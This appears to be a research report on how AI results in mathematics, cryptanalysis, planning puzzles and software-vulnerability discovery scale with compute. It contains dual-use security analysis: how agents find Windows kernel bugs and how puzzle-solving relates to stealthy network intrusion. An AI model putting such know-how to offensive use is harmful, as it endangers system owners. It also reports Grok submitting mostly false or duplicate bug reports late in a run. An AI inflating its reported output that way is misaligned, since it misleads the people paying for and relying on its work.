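Competition problems no longer distinguish between the best provers. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists three that were tested on the 2025 Putnam. ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, while AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. Some have since been applied to research mathematics.

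The FrontierMath benchmark gave the clearest sign of a ceiling. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, reported running GPT-5 on the problems 32 times. Each doubling of the number of runs added fewer solved problems than the last, and the share solved at least once stayed below 50%. Across all Epoch's runs of every model it had tried, 57% of the problems were solved at least once. Epoch estimated that many more runs would raise this to at most about 70%.

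That limit applied to the models of 2025. McFadyen and colleagues later found that each new generation of models could solve more FrontierMath problems and also gained from larger budgets. Epoch's curve was a reasonable guide to the results of more GPT-5 runs, but not to how its successors would perform.

### Open problems in 2026

Nobody knows in advance how much search an open problem needs, or whether current tools can solve it. In 2026 AI systems solved many open problems, some of them very famous. The developers have disclosed the compute used for only some of these results.

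The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can, by developing a singularity in finite time. Willison's blog post of the same name (2026) quotes OpenAI's figures: its AI agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first one was launched and used about 130 billion output tokens, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours formalizing the proof in Lean. There were 10,000 agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026).

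The model was unreleased, so its true cost is unknown. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems in the project would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, Navier–Stokes accounts for about $6.5 million.

The result also shows why the exact statement being proved matters. Howlett (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems to qualify for the $1 million prize only through a controversial loophole. In November, mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution.

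On October 6, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, puts the average compute per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) converts this very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

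OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on around 9% of them. The three-hour average covers only the successes and leaves out the compute used on failures. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as settling special cases. Of the results, 42% came with complete Lean proofs. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

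One result in the release, about the zeros of the zeta function, needed more than the usual procedure. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros within a certain vertical strip lie on its center line. The model proved that none of them has a real part above 7/8, which rules out a quarter of the strip. Earlier proofs had excluded only a thin, narrowing sliver. OpenAI did not say how much compute the proof took, but Leech and colleagues suspect that it took far more than three hours.

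On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes it as 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers the next day and confirmed it. In ordinary mathematics, the proof fills about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). No human referee could get through a proof this long, so checking it requires fast verification software.

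Alpöge did not disclose how much of Anthropic's computing power he used (Grey Enlightenment, *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan*, 2026). He did describe who contributed what in a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had seen two quite different ideas work together in a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards a matching situation for the real problem. From there Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline runs from a result that OpenAI announced on October 6 to the finished proof on November 16, less than six weeks later.

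**Matrix multiplication.** Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the school method takes about n<sup>3</sup> operations. Decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to fall eventually to 2. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim to have proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4. The claimed result combines a faster method with a proof that no method can do better, which has to cover every possible algorithm, including ones nobody has thought of.

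**3SUM and shortest paths.** The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. Computer scientists had long assumed that the running-time exponents for these problems, 2 and 3, could not be lowered, and based many hardness results on that assumption. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which the two researchers simplified and strengthened. The practical gain is tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent saves less than 2% of the work, even if the new method has no extra overhead.

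There appears to be no public compute figure for the matrix multiplication result or for this one.

### Does AI mainly find counterexamples?

One possible explanation for the surge is that AI is good at brute search, which suits refuting general claims because a single counterexample is enough. Someone with enough compute could generate and test millions of candidates without deeply understanding the subject. If AI mainly worked this way, counterexamples should make up an unusually large share of its results.

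In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share as in the AI results in OpenAI's October release (78 of 372), although that release covers a much broader set of problems.

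These counts rule out the idea that AI succeeds only where the answer is one small object. Search could still explain the successes, because finding a general proof is also a search. The two kinds of result are also hard to separate. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof refutes the claim that smooth flows always stay smooth, but proving that the flow breaks down took a long argument.

### How much of the surge came from compute?

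The direct test would give an older model the same 4,000 problems and the same budget that OpenAI's model had in October. No laboratory appears to have published such a comparison, so the evidence is indirect.

The hundreds of ordinary results are more likely due to better models than to more compute. Any university department could have spent $100 to $1,000 per problem well before October, so if compute had been the main obstacle, mathematicians could have obtained these solutions with earlier models. AlphaProof's training supports the same conclusion under controlled conditions. By the end of training, it could solve about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 rounds of search each, while earlier versions of the same network could not reach that level even with vastly more search.

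Among the hardest problems, Navier–Stokes took thousands of times as many tokens as the average October result, and the 7/8 theorem also needed special treatment. OpenAI said "the step change in performance" of its model was one reason it started the Navier–Stokes project, so even that project used a better model as well as more compute.

A large amount of inference compute was not enough by itself to prove the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's September project, which covered all the open Millennium Prize problems, used about 170 billion tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes and did not prove the hypothesis. When Alpöge and Claude succeeded in November, they had OpenAI's October result to build on, a different model, and Alpöge's idea of where to look. Any of these could have made the difference. More compute could have too, since nobody outside Anthropic knows how much they used.

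Information also passes between competing groups. Alpöge and Buckmaster had worked on Navier–Stokes for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex, before their breakthrough in August. OpenAI began its own project after hearing a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Although the rumor included no proof, it gave OpenAI reason to think that money spent on the project would not be wasted.

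Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, did not anticipate the Riemann proof. According to Mowshowitz, they expected a solution in the 2040s as late as July, and around 2035 just before the announcement. A compute curve for the models of early 2026 would probably have done no better, because the proof came from a later model and built on an intermediate result that did not yet exist.

### From proofs to ciphers

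Results in cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in cryptography, can often be checked as exactly as a proof in Lean, since a proposed key either decrypts a message or doesn't. Progress depends on ideas that narrow the search.

A historical puzzle shows how much one such idea can matter. Widely used US standards for elliptic-curve cryptography rely on "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000, and some people suspected that the agency had picked them to create a secret weakness. An NSA employee had recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, so human searchers concentrated on phrases. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the real source in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock.

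The seeds are 160 bits long, which allows about 10<sup>48</sup> values, while a clock that counts whole seconds takes only about 32 million values in a year. Anyone with the right generator could therefore try every starting time in a period of several years and check whether it produced a published seed. No amount of computing would have worked under the joke-phrase theory, because the answer was not among the candidates. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result. The result makes a deliberate weakness in the curves much less plausible, but it does nothing to break them.

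The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5 are in cryptography in use today. The two companies said that the newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are not affected. Both now plan to switch to those standards earlier, in the first half of 2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Like the companies, the agency saw no immediate threat.

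Outsiders don't know the methods or the compute used, so they can't place this discovery on a scaling curve. Two companies made it separately, which suggests that it didn't depend on one laboratory's unusual luck or spending, although a rumor could have prompted one of them to look, as with Navier–Stokes. Cryptanalysis also differs from most tasks in this area because one success can be reused so widely. An attacker who wants to break into a thousand networks has to repeat much of the work for each one, whereas a weakness in a common algorithm has to be discovered only once, and the same idea then applies wherever the algorithm is in use. The risk therefore depends on whether the best-equipped searcher succeeds even once, and an average success rate is a poor guide for forecasting it.

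## Planning and combinatorial puzzles

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) includes a small example with four blocks. Block 3 sits on block 1, which sits on block 4, and block 2 is on the table beside them. The goal is to have block 2 on block 4 and block 3 on block 1. A robot hand can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The shortest plan has four moves:

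1. Move block 3 to the table.
2. Move block 1 to the table.
3. Move block 2 onto block 4.
4. Move block 3 back onto block 1.

Block 3 is already on block 1 at the start, so the plan has to undo half of the goal before it can reach the other half. A search that never accepts a move that undoes part of the goal would not find this plan. The number of possible arrangements also grows quickly, from 73 with four blocks to about 59 million with ten.

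Puzzles like this are useful for studying inference compute because researchers can make them harder one block at a time, generate new ones no model has seen, and check every answer exactly. Researchers usually write them in PDDL, a language for specifying the available actions, what each requires and what it changes. They can then compare language models with classical planners, which are programs that search systematically for a plan.

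### Small blocks and renamed blocks

*PlanBench* (2022) introduced a widely used set of planning tests and found that even GPT-4 failed most of the block-stacking problems. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reported that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of PlanBench's 600 basic block-stacking problems, which have only three to five blocks and need at most 16 steps.

o1-preview solved only 52.8% of the problems when misleading words replaced the usual names for the actions and relations, and 37.3% when random strings did. Renaming doesn't change the logic of a problem, so the model was relying partly on familiar words. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that it averaged 111 seconds on each random-string problem. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each.

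### Logic grids and repeated attempts

*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) measured how much repeated attempts help as puzzles get larger. Its 1,000 logic puzzles each describe a row of houses and give clues such as "the person who likes milk is Eric". The solver has to work out who lives in each house, what they drink and so on. A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)<sup>M</sup> possible answers, which is 1,296 for three houses and four attributes and about 10<sup>17</sup> for six of each.

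| Method | Under 10<sup>3</sup> answers | 10<sup>3</sup> to 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>6</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup> | Over 10<sup>10</sup> | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4o, majority vote of 128 | 84.7% | 32.1% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o, any of 128 correct | 99.7% | 92.9% | 49.0% | 7.0% | 69.1% |
| o1-preview | 98.1% | 88.2% | 59.5% | 17.0% | 71.4% |
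| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% | 81.0% |

Majority voting lost most of the benefit of the extra attempts. But voting is unnecessary here because a short program can check each answer against the clues. A user with such a program could realistically match the "any of 128" row.

GPT-4o's coverage of the largest puzzles nearly tripled between 32 and 128 attempts, from 2.5% (5 puzzles) to 7.0% (14 puzzles). Lin and colleagues concluded that even 128 attempts could not overcome the difficulty of these puzzles, but their data show coverage still rising steeply, with no plateau.

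Longer reasoning was a much better use of tokens than repeated attempts. o1-preview generated about 5,300 hidden reasoning tokens per puzzle, ten times as many as GPT-4o generated in one attempt. o1-preview's scores are the best of three runs, but those three runs together used less than a quarter of the tokens of 128 GPT-4o attempts and solved more than twice as many of the largest puzzles. Some of that advantage must come from o1-preview's training.

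The researchers also counted how often Z3, a standard logic solver, had to backtrack on each puzzle. On puzzles where Z3 backtracked up to about 20 times, o1-preview wrote roughly 400 reasoning tokens per Z3 backtrack. Above 30 backtracks, its reasoning stopped getting longer even as the puzzles got harder.

### Collapse on larger puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, reported a more dramatic version of this pattern. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles at increasing sizes, with limits of up to 64,000 tokens. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves. The others involved swapping checkers, ferrying people across a river and rearranging blocks.

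Accuracy fell to almost zero once puzzles passed a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle. Near that size, the models also began to use fewer reasoning tokens, although they had plenty left. Repeated attempts didn't help on the largest puzzles at any budget tested. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle didn't help either.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiment had mistaken practical limits for failures of reasoning. Three of the objections concern the design:

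- **Output limits:** A full solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves. At ten tokens per move, it would need about five times the token limit.
- **Unsolvable puzzles:** With six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, the river puzzle has no solution, but the models still got a zero for not solving it.
- **A harder question than intended:** The prompt for the blocks puzzle asked for the shortest plan, which is much harder to find than any valid plan. The checker would have accepted either.

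Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the moves for 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

These objections explain only some of the failures. As Lawsen acknowledges, most models failed before nine disks, and a solution for 12 would have fitted within the limit. Lawsen suggests that models cut long answers short before the limit forced them to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the river puzzle with just three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise, so success at it is weak evidence of a model's ability to search.

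The Tower of Hanoi requires almost no search, because a simple rule determines every move. It mainly tests whether a model can carry out a long procedure without a mistake. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five disks, which take 31 moves. If it solved those 95% of the time and its error rate per move stayed constant, it should have solved eight disks, which take 255 moves, about 66% of the time. Instead, almost every eight-disk solution in its reasoning was wrong. Either the model made mistakes at a higher rate on longer tasks, as Zhao found with chains of arithmetic, or it stopped attempting the task, as Lawsen argues. The river puzzle is better evidence of weak search, because its solution is short and the hard part is choosing the moves.

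### Newer models against classical planners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used far larger problems than PlanBench, with up to 477 blocks and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. Its 360 problems were newly generated, 45 in each of eight domains from an international planning competition, and a validator checked every plan. The models could not use tools. GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, solved 245, more than Scorpion Maidu, the strongest of the three classical planners tested.

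| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running elevators) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 |
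| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems when names were replaced with random strings. Its reasoning showed that it sometimes recognised a familiar puzzle, such as Sokoban, despite the random names. But it solved only seven fewer problems in total across the four domains it never recognised, so memory of the puzzles can't explain most of its success.

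These scores measure more than search. On Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. That method works for any number of blocks, so a 477-block problem needs a long, careful answer but very little search. Similarly, the elevator in Miconic can always carry passengers one at a time, so Gemini's nine failures there were probably slips in long plans. Sokoban requires much more search, because one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and the classical planner did clearly better there.

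Long answers have become much more reliable. GPT-5 wrote one valid Miconic plan with 1,729 steps. If errors are independent, a model must get fewer than one step in 2,000 wrong to have an even chance of finishing a plan that long.

The planners used far less compute. Each ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and a 30-minute limit, and typically took seconds when it succeeded. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 problems, needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run. Classical planners also remain well ahead at finding the shortest plan. But the two methods have different strengths, so using whichever of Gemini and Scorpion Maidu did better in each domain would solve 279 of the 360 problems.

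### Writing or calling a solver

A model can get both kinds of strength by describing the problem in PDDL and passing it to a planner. The search runs on an ordinary processor at almost no cost, and the model only has to describe the problem correctly. If the description is faulty, some systems repair it step by step until the planner can use it. According to *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), one such system raised the accuracy of smaller models nearly to that of frontier models. But it used a frontier model to choose each repair, so the cost rose with the number of repairs. The paper instead trains a small local model to choose the repairs.

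*TESS* (2026) points out that most of these hybrids still handle only small, standard planning problems and struggle when there are many objects. Describing the problem can therefore become the bottleneck. A planner can also return a valid plan for an incorrect description of the problem, just as Lean can certify a proof of a mistranslated statement.

A forecast based on how success varies with reasoning tokens can therefore badly understate what a model can do with tools. A model that fails to list 32,767 moves, however many tokens it is given, may need only a few thousand to write a program that lists them.

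### What ARC-AGI scores cost

The ARC-AGI puzzles provide one of the best public records of score against cost, because the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, publishes both for each model. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. A proposed rule is easy to test on the examples, although a wrong rule may also fit them.

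*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports the best entry's result in the 2025 competition. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* gives the December 2025 figures for GPT-5.2. The 2026 figures come from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* and *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*.

| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Best 2025 competition entry | 24% | $0.20 |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high effort | 52.9% | $1.90 |
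| Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 62.2% | $1.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, medium effort | 71.7% | $2.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | 72.1% | $2.74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, maximum effort (July 2026) | 61.4% | $0.04 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash beat GPT-5.2's score less than eight months later at about a fiftieth of the price. That is a faster price decline than the median of 73-fold a year that Ruiloba Portilla estimated for a broad index of benchmarks.

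Spending more on the same model helped only up to a point. Going from low to medium effort cost 42% more and raised Opus 4.8's score by 9.5 points, but going from medium to high effort cost another 15% and added only 0.4 points. On the easier ARC-AGI-1, maximum effort cost more than twice as much as high effort and added half a point. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this flattening as typical. Newer models have since passed the level where Opus 4.8 flattened, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reaching 95.8% by November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

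ARC Prize entries must run offline within strict compute limits, so the competition shows how much scores can improve without large amounts of compute. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best ARC-AGI-2 entry scored 91.25% this year, up from 24.03% in 2025. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading system, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Its agents write programs that transform the grids, test them and revise the results. The system had four modest GPUs for twelve hours, or about 12 GPU-minutes for each of 240 tasks.

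Search without any language model is cheaper still but much weaker. Case and Danger built an evolutionary program search that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for $0.000035 each (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*).

### When nobody explains the rules

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games in which the player has to discover the rules and even the goal by acting. At launch, every frontier model scored below 1%, according to R&D World. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of up to 99.9%. The scores depended heavily on which of two scaffolds was used. The standard scaffold keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and compacts long transcripts.

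| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the standard scaffold, the run at maximum effort had the highest score and the lowest cost, probably because a model that thinks harder before each move needs fewer moves. Cost in these charts therefore depends on how the games went, rather than on a budget the evaluator set in advance, so a forecaster can't use the charts to see how score changes with compute per attempt.

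At every effort setting, the model scored far lower with the standard scaffold than it did with the adapter at the lowest setting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar jump for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after OpenAI turned on the same two features. Scores that stay low as effort increases may therefore be due to the scaffold, and an attacker can choose a better one.

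### How far puzzles resemble real operations

ARC Prize argued in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that the games, like real tasks, require dealing with novelty and ambiguity, planning, and adapting. It was more cautious in its later report on Astra, noting that the games have fixed rules and clear endings and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

The games do test how much a model can learn from each action, which matters in a real operation. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. An intruder in a computer network also has reason to limit the number of actions, because each one may alert a defender. If thinking for longer reduces the number of risky actions, inference compute is more useful in such an operation than in a puzzle that can be retried without penalty.

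Some systems use fewer actions by building their own simulator. Tycho, an entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, writes a program that models the game, tries to prove the program wrong, and uses it for planning. It scored 100% on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, at a cost of $2,986. Once the simulator is accurate, classical search can do the planning with little compute.

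Outside a game, building an accurate simulator is much harder. In ARC-AGI-3, an action always has the same effect in the same situation, so a rule stays true once the model has found it. In a cyber attack, a defender can change the rules by patching a machine or resetting a password. Hidden information also makes a plan larger, because the right next step depends on what the last one revealed. If each of ten steps can have two outcomes, a complete plan has to cover 1,024 sequences of outcomes. An agent can avoid writing all of these out by replanning as it goes.

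Puzzle results are therefore most informative about operations that an attacker can rehearse, for example on a copy of the target's software. To forecast other operations, forecasters need tests in which mistakes have lasting consequences and the agent has to discover the state of the system for itself, as it does in multi-step attacks on simulated networks.

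## Finding software vulnerabilities

Someone looking for a flaw in a program can usually test guesses on a private copy without alerting anyone. Programmers have automated this search for decades with fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs until one makes it fail. Google has run fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines since 2016. By 2020 the fuzzers had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in open-source projects.

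### The price of the next bug

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how fuzzing scales with computing power. Twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time, but finding more bugs in the same time may require doubling the number of machines for each additional bug.

The data cover almost 300 open-source programs, two popular fuzzers and more than four years of processor time. On 25 programs with known flaws, 512 machines would find in under a minute what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But on the same programs, the number of additional flaws found in eight minutes rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of machines (R² = 97%). Returns were even worse for some programs. For one, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

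Böhme and Falk simulated 512 machines by speeding up the clock on recordings of long runs. This assumes that machines lose no time coordinating with each other, so real machines would do somewhat worse.

A simple model explains both results. Suppose a random input triggers bug *i* with probability p<sub>i</sub>. The expected number of different bugs found after n inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n</sup>]

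This is the coverage formula, summed over bugs. If one input in 1,000 triggers the easiest bug, one in 10,000 the next, one in 100,000 the next, and so on, each tenfold increase in inputs finds about one more bug. Finding the first three bugs again takes about as many inputs as it did the first time, so ten times as many machines can do it in a tenth of the time.

The law gives an advantage to whoever searches first and fixes what they find. In an example from the paper, Google has stopped finding bugs with its 25,000 machines, so it uses 2.5 million for a month and fixes the five new bugs it finds. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines, 100 times as many again, to find at most five more bugs in a month.

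### Do language-model agents follow the same law?

A fuzzer uses little information about the program it is testing. A language-model agent can read the code, guess where a flaw might be and write an input to test the guess, so its returns to extra compute could follow a different curve.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on finding vulnerabilities in Windows. Each agent received one of twelve components, without source code or any hint of where a flaw might be. It could run experiments on an isolated machine, and it had to support every report with a program that caused a crash. The researchers replayed each crash on fresh machines. A language model then checked whether the agent's explanation fitted the crash and whether the bug was new.

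Each model searched each of the twelve components once, with a budget of 3 million output tokens (only the tokens the model writes). The table adds up the bugs across all components, and a bug that two models found counts once for each model.

| Model | Bugs after 2 million tokens | Bugs after 3 million tokens | Total cost | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 73 | 116 | $4,318 | $37 |
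| Claude Opus 5 | 42 | 56 | $9,788 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | 24 | 25 | $4,120 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 | 19 | $208 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 15 | $2,478 | $165 |
| GLM 5.3 | 8 | 13 | $5,020 | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 4 | $92 | $23 |

Kim and colleagues also give the bug count after the first million tokens for three of the models, which allows a rough test of the fuzzing law. Going from 2 to 3 million tokens is about 0.58 of a doubling, so under the law it should add about 0.58 times as many bugs as going from 1 to 2 million.

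| Model | First million | Second million | Third million | Third million, predicted by the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 | 22 | 43 | 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18 | 6 | 1 | 3–4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 | 7 | 2 | 4 |

Sol did much better than the law predicts, and the other two did worse. Sol's late surge could be partly luck, because each model had only one run per component and 99 of Sol's 116 bugs came from three components. But longer runs also had high returns in a second experiment, which repeated Sol's search with three programs for analysing code and stopped at 2 million tokens. With the program from the main test, Sol averaged 46 bugs in the first million tokens and 24 in the second. With the other two, it found 46 and then 39, and 41 and then 46. A better tool can therefore help the same model keep finding bugs at a high rate for longer.

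Whether a flat curve matters depends on what each additional bug costs. If Grok's spending was spread evenly over the run, its last million tokens cost almost $1,400 and yielded one bug. DeepSeek's curve had flattened nearly as much, but its last two bugs cost only about $35 each.

Grok also kept submitting reports as it found fewer new bugs. All 18 of its reports in the first million tokens described valid new bugs, compared with 6 of 12 in the second million and 1 of 12 in the third. Without a reliable way to replay crashes, someone paying for the extra tokens would mostly have received false or repeated reports.

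A searcher can also buy more runs instead of longer ones. The researchers counted the bugs that still crashed a version of Windows from nine months later. One run of all seven models cost $26,000 and found 70 different bugs. Eleven runs of Sol alone, with varying tools, cost roughly $30,000 in total and found 125. At least 58 of these turned up in only one run, or about five per run, so a twelfth run would probably have added about five more. At around $2,750 a run, those would cost over $500 each, compared with an average of about $240 for the first 125. New bugs were getting more expensive, but Sol was not close to running out of them.

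The number of bugs is a poor measure of how dangerous they are. The two experiments together found 146 different bugs that still crashed the newer version, but only 21 were in the two most serious classes, which could let an attacker run code or gain extra privileges.

### Reading a flaw without seeing it

Extra tokens let agents read more code, but the Windows results mostly suggest that unread code was not why they missed bugs. Across the 84 runs, the number of bugs found had almost no correlation with the number of functions (small units of code) the agent inspected (−0.04), and a somewhat higher correlation with the number of experiments it ran (+0.29).

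The valid reports identified bugs in 154 functions, and each model had inspected between 47% and 89% of them. GLM inspected 113 of these functions but reported bugs in only 13, while Opus inspected 90 and reported bugs in 52.

The same thing happened with 77 of the 110 findings that still crashed the newer version of Windows. By the time one model reported the bug, another had already inspected the same function, and it never reported a bug there. In one case, GLM, one of the weakest models in the test, reported a bug after about 600,000 output tokens. The other six models had all inspected the function within their first 58,000 output tokens and missed the bug.

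So a model that has missed a flaw while reading the code may need a better idea more than it needs more reading. Different models also miss different flaws. Of the 70 bugs from the main experiment that still worked on the newer version, only 16 were found by more than one model. Microsoft fixed 228 flaws in these components over the nine months, and the seven models together had found only 58 of them.

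### What one more run adds

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, tested more models on a single target, a commercial-grade web service whose flaws were not public. They ran each of 24 combinations of model and scaffold twice over about 150 files. They counted 265 different security flaws after a review that included attempts to reproduce them.

The most successful combination, which used GLM-5.3, found 160 of them (60.4%) in its two runs. Thirty-eight flaws (14.3%) were each found by only one model. The true number of flaws in the code is unknown, so 60.4% is an upper limit on the share that GLM-5.3 found.

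A single run found between 68% and 91% of the flaws that the same model found in two runs, so the second run added between 10% and 47%. The overlap between runs gives a rough estimate of how many flaws were left to find. GLM-5.3 averaged 121 flaws per run, so about 82 must have appeared in both. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by counting how many animals in one catch were also in an earlier one. If all the flaws within GLM-5.3's reach were equally easy to find, there would be about 180 of them. Some are certainly harder to find than others, so the real number is higher. Still, the model probably found most of the flaws that were easy for it, while missing many that other models found.

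Cheap models did very well on the web service. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 105.5 flaws per run at $0.11 each, and Claude Opus 5 averaged 76.5 at $1.34 each. On the Windows components, Opus 5 found 56 bugs and Luna's successor found four. GLM-5.3 fell from first on the web service to second-last on Windows. The two studies used different scaffolds and standards of proof, but such a large reversal suggests that cheap models can find many ordinary flaws and far fewer of the flaws in heavily tested system software.

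The scaffold mattered too, especially for weaker models. Galea Curmi and Wilde compared a minimal prompt with a detailed one that listed types of flaw and common false alarms. The detailed prompt raised GLM-5.1's average from 30.5 flaws per run to 71.5, and GPT-5.5's from 80 to 86.5. GLM-5.1 cost about five times as much per run with the detailed prompt, so part of its gain may have come from doing more work. Extending the detailed prompt with a map of how the program's functions connect helped only the smallest of the four models tested.

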